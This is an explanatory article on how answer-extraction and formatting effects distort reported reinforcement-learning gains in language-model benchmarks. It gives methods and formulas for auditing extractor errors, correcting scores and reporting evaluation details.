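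The 32B pair lacked the difference in formatting habits that produces a format gain. The base model already used a box in 99.2% of its responses when the prompt asked for one, and the trained model did so in only 14.8% when the prompt didn't ask. Under the plain prompt, the extractors agreed partly by coincidence. The MATH extractor measured gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points, but it found answers in at most 3% of the base model's responses and 19% of the trained model's. The fixed extractor measured similar gains using most of the responses. One pair isn't enough to tell whether the difference from the smaller models comes from size, the training recipe or the base model.

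The format share also depends on the prompt. In an earlier pilot, Lyu replaced the models' default instructions with a different request for a boxed letter. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the reported gain was 18.0 points and the fixed gain was 12.4, so the format share was 31%. With the main study's two prompts, the shares for the same pair and benchmark were 88% and 86%.

The pilot also exposes a gap in the definition. The fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's responses and 24% of the trained model's. When it found one, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Training had mostly taught the model to state an answer. That is an improvement for users, so it isn't format gain, but it doesn't show that the model knew more.

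A fixed extractor can also favor the less accurate model. In a pilot comparing a Llama-3.1-8B base model with its trained version, training moved answers away from the places Lyu's extractor searches. On 100 questions, that extractor measured a 19-point loss from training, while the MATH extractor measured no change and the Open-Reasoner-Zero extractor measured a 5-point gain. Among responses with a readable answer, the trained model was slightly more accurate than its base. The 82% excludes this pair because Lyu requires the fixed extractor to find answers at similar rates in both models.

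Most importantly, the study did not break down any published gain. Lyu wrote the prompts, generated new responses and applied the box-first extractors to benchmarks on which the extractors' developers don't use them. Only one of the 46 comparisons used the Qwen2.5-Math extractor on MMLU, as its developers do, and the format share in that comparison was 38%.

SimpleRL-Zoo reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU, a gain of 18.6 points. In Lyu's responses to the boxed prompt, the gain was 3.8 points under the fixed extractor and 31.8 under a box-only one. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor, whose code is the basis for the published evaluation, gave a loss of 12.2 points. None of these matches the published gain, and finding out how much of that gain was format gain would require the original prompts and settings. The risk extends beyond this study, since at least 13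 of the 17 comparable results Lyu examined in recent releases came from answers extracted from text.

### Strict and lenient scores

A related experiment controlled the training itself and added human labels. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained small models on GSM8K and scored their responses in two ways. The strict scorer is a hash-sign rule like strict-match, and the lenient one falls back on the last number when the strict one finds nothing. The gain under the strict scorer then splits exactly into two parts:

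strict gain = (lenient − strict, before training) − (lenient − strict, after training) + lenient gain

The first two terms together measure how much training narrowed the gap between the scorers. In the table, accuracies are in percent and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Strict, before | Strict, after | From closing the gap | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | +59.7 | +4.6 |
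| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | +26.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | +14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | +15.8 | +4.1 |

The smallest Qwen model improved almost sevenfold under the strict scorer, but about 93% of that improvement came from closing the gap between the scorers. Rewording the prompt alone raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%.

The lenient scorer also makes mistakes, so Chang and colleagues had two people label a sample of responses without knowing which model had written them. Based on the labels, the estimated gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B is between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how one counts the unclear responses. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for that gain runs from −27 to +30 points, which is too wide to tell whether the model's answers improved. But even if the true gain is at the top of that interval, the strict scorer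 overstated it by at least 34 points.

Changing the reward gives more direct evidence of the cause. When the researchers kept rewarding correct answers but stopped requiring the hash signs, the strict gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged across three training runs, fell from 62.7 points to 7.3, and the gain for SmolLM2 disappeared.

Format effects can also make training look harmful. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B put a number after the hash signs in 95% of its responses when the prompt asked for that. After training with boxed answers, this share fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five runs and rose slightly in the fifth. Most of the responses that did not follow the requested format used a box instead. On the harder benchmark MATH-500, one of these models lost 10.4 points under a strict scorer that looked for the hash signs. Under a scorer that searched the whole response, its score changed by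 only +0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The drop under the strict scorer came mainly from the model following the format instruction less often, not from a decline in mathematical ability.

Other training studies have had the same problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.13 but lenient accuracy by only 0.03, and concludes that what carried over was mostly format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scorer took the last option mentioned in a response, which penalised models that gave an answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. This gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the researchers extracted the answer from the line that the prompt had asked for.

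### The dispute over baselines

The wider debate about these gains predates both Lyu's study and Chang and colleagues'. In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers gave the untrained model a score well below the one its developers or an independent evaluation had reported. In several, even the trained model scored lower than the untrained one had in those other evaluations. A baseline that is too low can make a useless training method appear to work.

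The essay lists better answer parsing as one remedy, along with correct formats, recommended sampling settings, equal length limits and worked examples in the prompt. It doesn't separate their effects, so we can't tell how much of any shortfall came from extraction.

A low baseline also doesn't prove that the gain is false. If a better evaluation would add 15 points to both the untrained and the trained model, the gain would stay the same. The gain is overstated only if the better evaluation helps the untrained model more. Testing this requires running both models through the same improved evaluation, but Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers. They acknowledge that some of these comparisons are not fully fair, because the Qwen developers' figures come from prompts with worked examples. They also asked researchers to release their trained models and individual responses, which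 would let others run the test.

Two of the criticised teams, including Shao, Li and colleagues, have published evidence that bears on the question. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The team's later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that their results held up across several prompts, which counts against the idea that one badly chosen prompt produced them.

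But the same post shows that the baseline score depends heavily on the prompt. Putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards. This gives some support to the essay's claim that evaluators could get much of the improvement without training. It doesn't show that extraction was responsible, because a new prompt changes the responses themselves.

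*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tested the format explanation directly by comparing its method with training that rewarded only the correct format. The format reward alone improved the MATH-500 score by about 29 points, and rewarding correct answers to a single problem added another 7.4. By this measure, the format reward could account for about four-fifths of the gain on that benchmark. The remaining gain is still substantial, and the format reward's share was smaller across all the benchmarks tested, where it raised the average score by about 11 points and rewarding correct answers added 5.8 more.

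Training length also seems to matter. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded only for format kept pace with one rewarded for correct answers for the first 15 steps, then barely improved through step 100 while the other model pulled ahead. Chang and colleagues also found that gains under their lenient scorer grew with longer training. A large gain from a very short run is therefore more likely to come mostly from format than one that builds up over a long run.

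## How to check and report an extraction step

An evaluator can catch most of these problems before publishing a score. This requires only the stored responses, a second extractor and people to read a few hundred responses per model.

### Comparing two extractors on stored responses

1. Store every response in full.
2. Run two extractors that work in different ways on all the responses, such as a text rule and an LLM extractor.
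3. Have people read every response for which the two return different answers, and a random sample of those for which they return the same one. The readers write down the intended answer, or "none".
4. Count each extractor's errors separately for each tested model.

The extractors need to work differently because similar ones make the same mistakes. The two box-only extractors in Lyu's study gave similar results, but they run the same algorithm, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Even extractors that work differently can share an error, so people also have to read some of the cases where they agree.

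The readers should not know which model wrote a response, what the answer key is or what either extractor returned. Lyu, who used Claude models as readers, did this by giving the responses random identifiers and shuffling the responses from all the models together. Lyu also decided in advance what would count as agreement between these readers and the fixed extractor, and by that standard the result was inconclusive. Lyu set aside a further 120 responses for a person to read, but nobody has read them.

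Suppose a model has 1,000 responses and the extractors agree on 920 of them. People read the other 80 and find that the text rule, which the evaluator plans to use, misread 50. They also read 300 of the 920 agreements. The text rule's error rate is then

error rate = (errors among disagreements + agreements × share of sampled agreements that are wrong) / all responses

If the 300 agreements contain no errors, the estimate is 50 / 1,000, or 5.0%. The true rate of shared errors is probably below 1%, which would add at most about nine errors and put the total between 5.0% and 5.9%. Reading 380 responses chosen at random would have given a much less precise estimate, about 5% plus or minus 2.2 points. The two-extractor check is more precise because people read the responses where errors are most likely.

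Verma advises testing an extractor on labelled responses that include awkward cases, such as several boxed expressions, units and malformed answers. This is a good way to find faults, but because the cases are hand-picked, only the random sample can be used to estimate how common the faults are.

### How many responses to read

A small sample without errors is only weak evidence that the extraction step is accurate. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, by the rule of dividing three by the sample size. At that rate, about 5% of such samples would contain no errors (0.97¹⁰⁰). An error rate of 3% is larger than many of the gaps between models that people care about.

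Measuring an error rate takes more labels than ruling out a high one. To estimate a rate e to within d, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / d²

For an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01², or about 750 labels. The table lists approximate numbers for other cases.

| True error rate | Labels for a margin of 2 points | Labels for a margin of 1 point |
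|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 750 |
| 5% | 460 | 1,820 |
| 10% | 860 | 3,460 |

These numbers are for one model. If an evaluator spreads 750 labels evenly over ten models, each gets 75, and a model with no errors in its 75 could still have a true error rate of almost 4%. Measuring the difference between two models' error rates to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 labels per model if both rates are near 2%.

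Pooling the labels from different groups of models hides the differences that distort comparisons. For example, when Lyu's fixed extractor took the letter after "Answer:", the Claude readers agreed with it on 98.6% of the 147 responses from base models but only 84.0% of the 50 from trained models.

Counting missed credit and false credit separately also helps, although one of the two rates will usually be estimated from few responses. If a model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 300 contains only about 30 wrong responses. Even if none of them received credit, the true false-credit rate could be over 9%. A 9% rate would add less than one point to this model's score, but it would add much more to the score of a model that is usually wrong.

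### Two published audits

In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) checked an LLM extractor with far fewer human labels. Their benchmark has three tasks: translating sentences into formal logic, judging which conclusions follow from given premises, and constructing a countermodel, an example in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. GPT-4o extracts each answer and tidies its notation, and a program then checks the result.

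The audit covered 100 random extractions, balanced across the tasks. GPT-4o received the original prompt, the response and the extracted answer, and judged whether each extraction was faithful. It flagged five. A person then read those five and ten of the other 95.

In one of the five, the extractor clearly erred by missing the tested model's revision to part of its answer. In another, GPT-4o correctly copied a malformed formula but did not repair it. The other three responses were self-contradictory, and the human reader considered the extractor's choice reasonable. Rabern and colleagues therefore report an accuracy of 98% to 99%.

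The main weakness is that GPT-4o checked its own extractions. If it extracted the wrong answer from a response, it could easily make the same mistake when checking and leave the error unflagged. The only safeguard was that a person read ten of the unflagged extractions. They found no errors, but that is compatible with a true error rate of about 26%, so more than 20 of the 95 unflagged extractions could have been wrong. That many errors is unlikely, but the audit can't rule it out.

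Even if a person had read all 100 and found one error, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from almost zero to 5.4%. The result also depends on how contradictory responses are counted. A stricter reader might have said that the three here had no valid answer, which would make all five flagged cases errors and lower the accuracy to 95%.

The audit gives no error rate for any single model, and 100 extractions split across ten models would provide only about ten for each. GPT-4o was one of the ten, so it also extracted answers from its own responses.

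None of this undermines the study's main finding. GPT-4o scored 86.3% at judging conclusions and 10.0% at constructing countermodels, a gap far too large for a few extraction errors to explain. OpenAI's o3 scored 98.7% on countermodels with the same extractor, so the extractor can evidently extract such answers. The audit would be much less reassuring if the finding were a three-point difference between two models.

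A second audit, done by hand alone, leaves a similar gap. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and checked 200 random responses. The text rules had extracted 98.5% of the answers correctly, which means three errors and a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.3% for the error rate. The sample averaged only six or seven responses per model, too few to estimate each model's error rate reliably.

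The study's main claim concerns 115 problems on which small models beat large ones by 28.4 points on average. Large models wrote longer responses to these problems, and telling them to be brief raised their accuracy by 26.3 points in a follow-up test. Hakim attributes this to overthinking. But one of the extraction patterns for mathematics takes a number after an equals sign, much like the loose rule that did badly in Verma's test. Longer working contains more intermediate results that such a pattern could extract by mistake.

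The audit can't show whether this happened. The 115 problems make up 7.7% of the benchmark, so only about 15 of the 200 checked responses would have come from them. Large models scored badly on these problems, so any extraction errors that hurt large models would be concentrated there. The error rate on these problems could therefore be much higher than the overall rate of 1.5%. A better audit would have sampled them separately, with enough responses from both small and large models.

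### Correcting a score for known errors

An evaluator who has measured an extractor's errors can estimate what the score would have been without those errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The paper applies it to language models that grade responses, but the formula works for any method that marks each response right or wrong.

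Let p be the measured score, a the true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct responses that receive credit (one minus the missed-credit rate) and q₀ the share of wrong responses that do not (one minus the false-credit rate). Rearranging the earlier formula for a measured score gives

a = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The formula requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1, which means a correct response must be more likely to receive credit than a wrong one.

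Suppose a model scores 69.5%, and the extraction step credits 92% of its correct responses and rejects 98% of its wrong ones. The model's estimated true accuracy is (0.695 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.675 / 0.90, or 75%.

The evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for each model. The next table adds a second model, B, whose correct responses are easier to extract. The last row shows both scores corrected with the models' average q₁, 95%.

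| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Correct responses credited (q₁) | 92% | 98% |
| Wrong responses rejected (q₀) | 98% | 98% |
| Measured score | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Corrected with the average rates | 72.6% | 74.3% |

Model A is better, but B has the higher measured score. Correcting each score with that model's own rates restores the right order. Correcting both with the average rates, or any other shared rates, leaves B ahead, because the correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number.

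Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased under differences between the labelled data and the test data that bias some other methods' estimates. But the formula still needs the q₀ and q₁ that apply to the responses being scored, so an evaluator should not borrow another model's error rates, and should estimate the rates again after changing the prompt or training the model further.

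The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, since q₀ and q₁ are themselves estimates. With n test responses, m₁ labelled correct responses and m₀ labelled wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + a² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Model A has 1,000 test responses and 400 labelled ones, 300 of which are correct. Its 95% interval is 75% plus or minus 4.1 points, and would be plus or minus 3.2 points if the error rates were known exactly. Neither interval is narrow enough to establish a three-point lead by itself, although comparing the models question by question could help.

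The third term in the formula contributes much more than the second here, so labelling more correct responses would narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

Labels from the two-extractor check need weighting before they go into the formula. In the earlier example, people read all 80 disagreements but only 300 of the 920 agreements, so each sampled agreement should count about three times. Without the weights, the extractor would look much worse than it is. If people have read every disagreement, it may be simpler to correct those responses by hand and use the sampled agreements only to estimate the remaining errors.

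### What to report

Verma and Lyu each recommend reporting some of the details a reader needs to interpret a score. The table combines their lists and adds two items that neither lists separately.

| Item | What to state | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor and version | the exact rule, or the model and its version | Verma; Lyu asks for the name |
| Full prompt | every instruction that an LLM extractor receives | – |
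| What the extractor sees | whether it receives the question, options or key | – |
| Several answers | which one counts, and what happens after a correction | Verma |
| Missing answers | whether they count as wrong, leave the total or get a second reading | Verma |
| Normalisation and comparison | how the program treats units, commas and equivalent forms | Verma |
| Extraction rate | the share of responses with an extracted answer, for each model | Lyu, for the base model |
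| Second extractor | the score it gives on the same responses | Lyu |

The extraction rate is probably the most useful number to add, because it takes no extra work to report and can change the meaning of a result. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model on two of their three logic tasks and found that its accuracy on the third, judging conclusions, fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. Most of the loss came from responses that never chose a conclusion. The share of responses that settled on an answer fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses barely changed, from 37.7% to 35.0%. Without the extraction rate, the drop would look as if training had damaged the model's judgement.

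To reveal truncation, Verma also asks evaluators to report the token limit, the typical and longest response lengths, the share of responses that reached the limit, and the conditions that stop generation.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a study of small language models, similarly recommends that evaluators publish the exact rule that turns text into a score and keep the full responses so that others can rescore them. For confidence levels that models state in words, it recommends reporting a separate extraction rate for each test condition, because a single rate per model can hide a prompt that the extractor handles badly.

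*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises outside evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to use the same scoring criteria for every model. They should also keep complete logs from both the tested model and any model that grades it, along with the prompt templates, scoring settings and exact version of the code.

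These records would let someone reconstruct most of the table. But the guidance on running and debugging evaluations doesn't require an extraction rate or separate measurements of scoring errors for each model, so an evaluator could follow it using only one pooled sample like Hakim's.

The document builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, which took public comments on it until the end of March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as a step towards voluntary adoption of consistent practices. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also describes the practices as voluntary and lists analysis and reporting as the last of three stages. For now, readers depend largely on evaluators choosing to publish these details.
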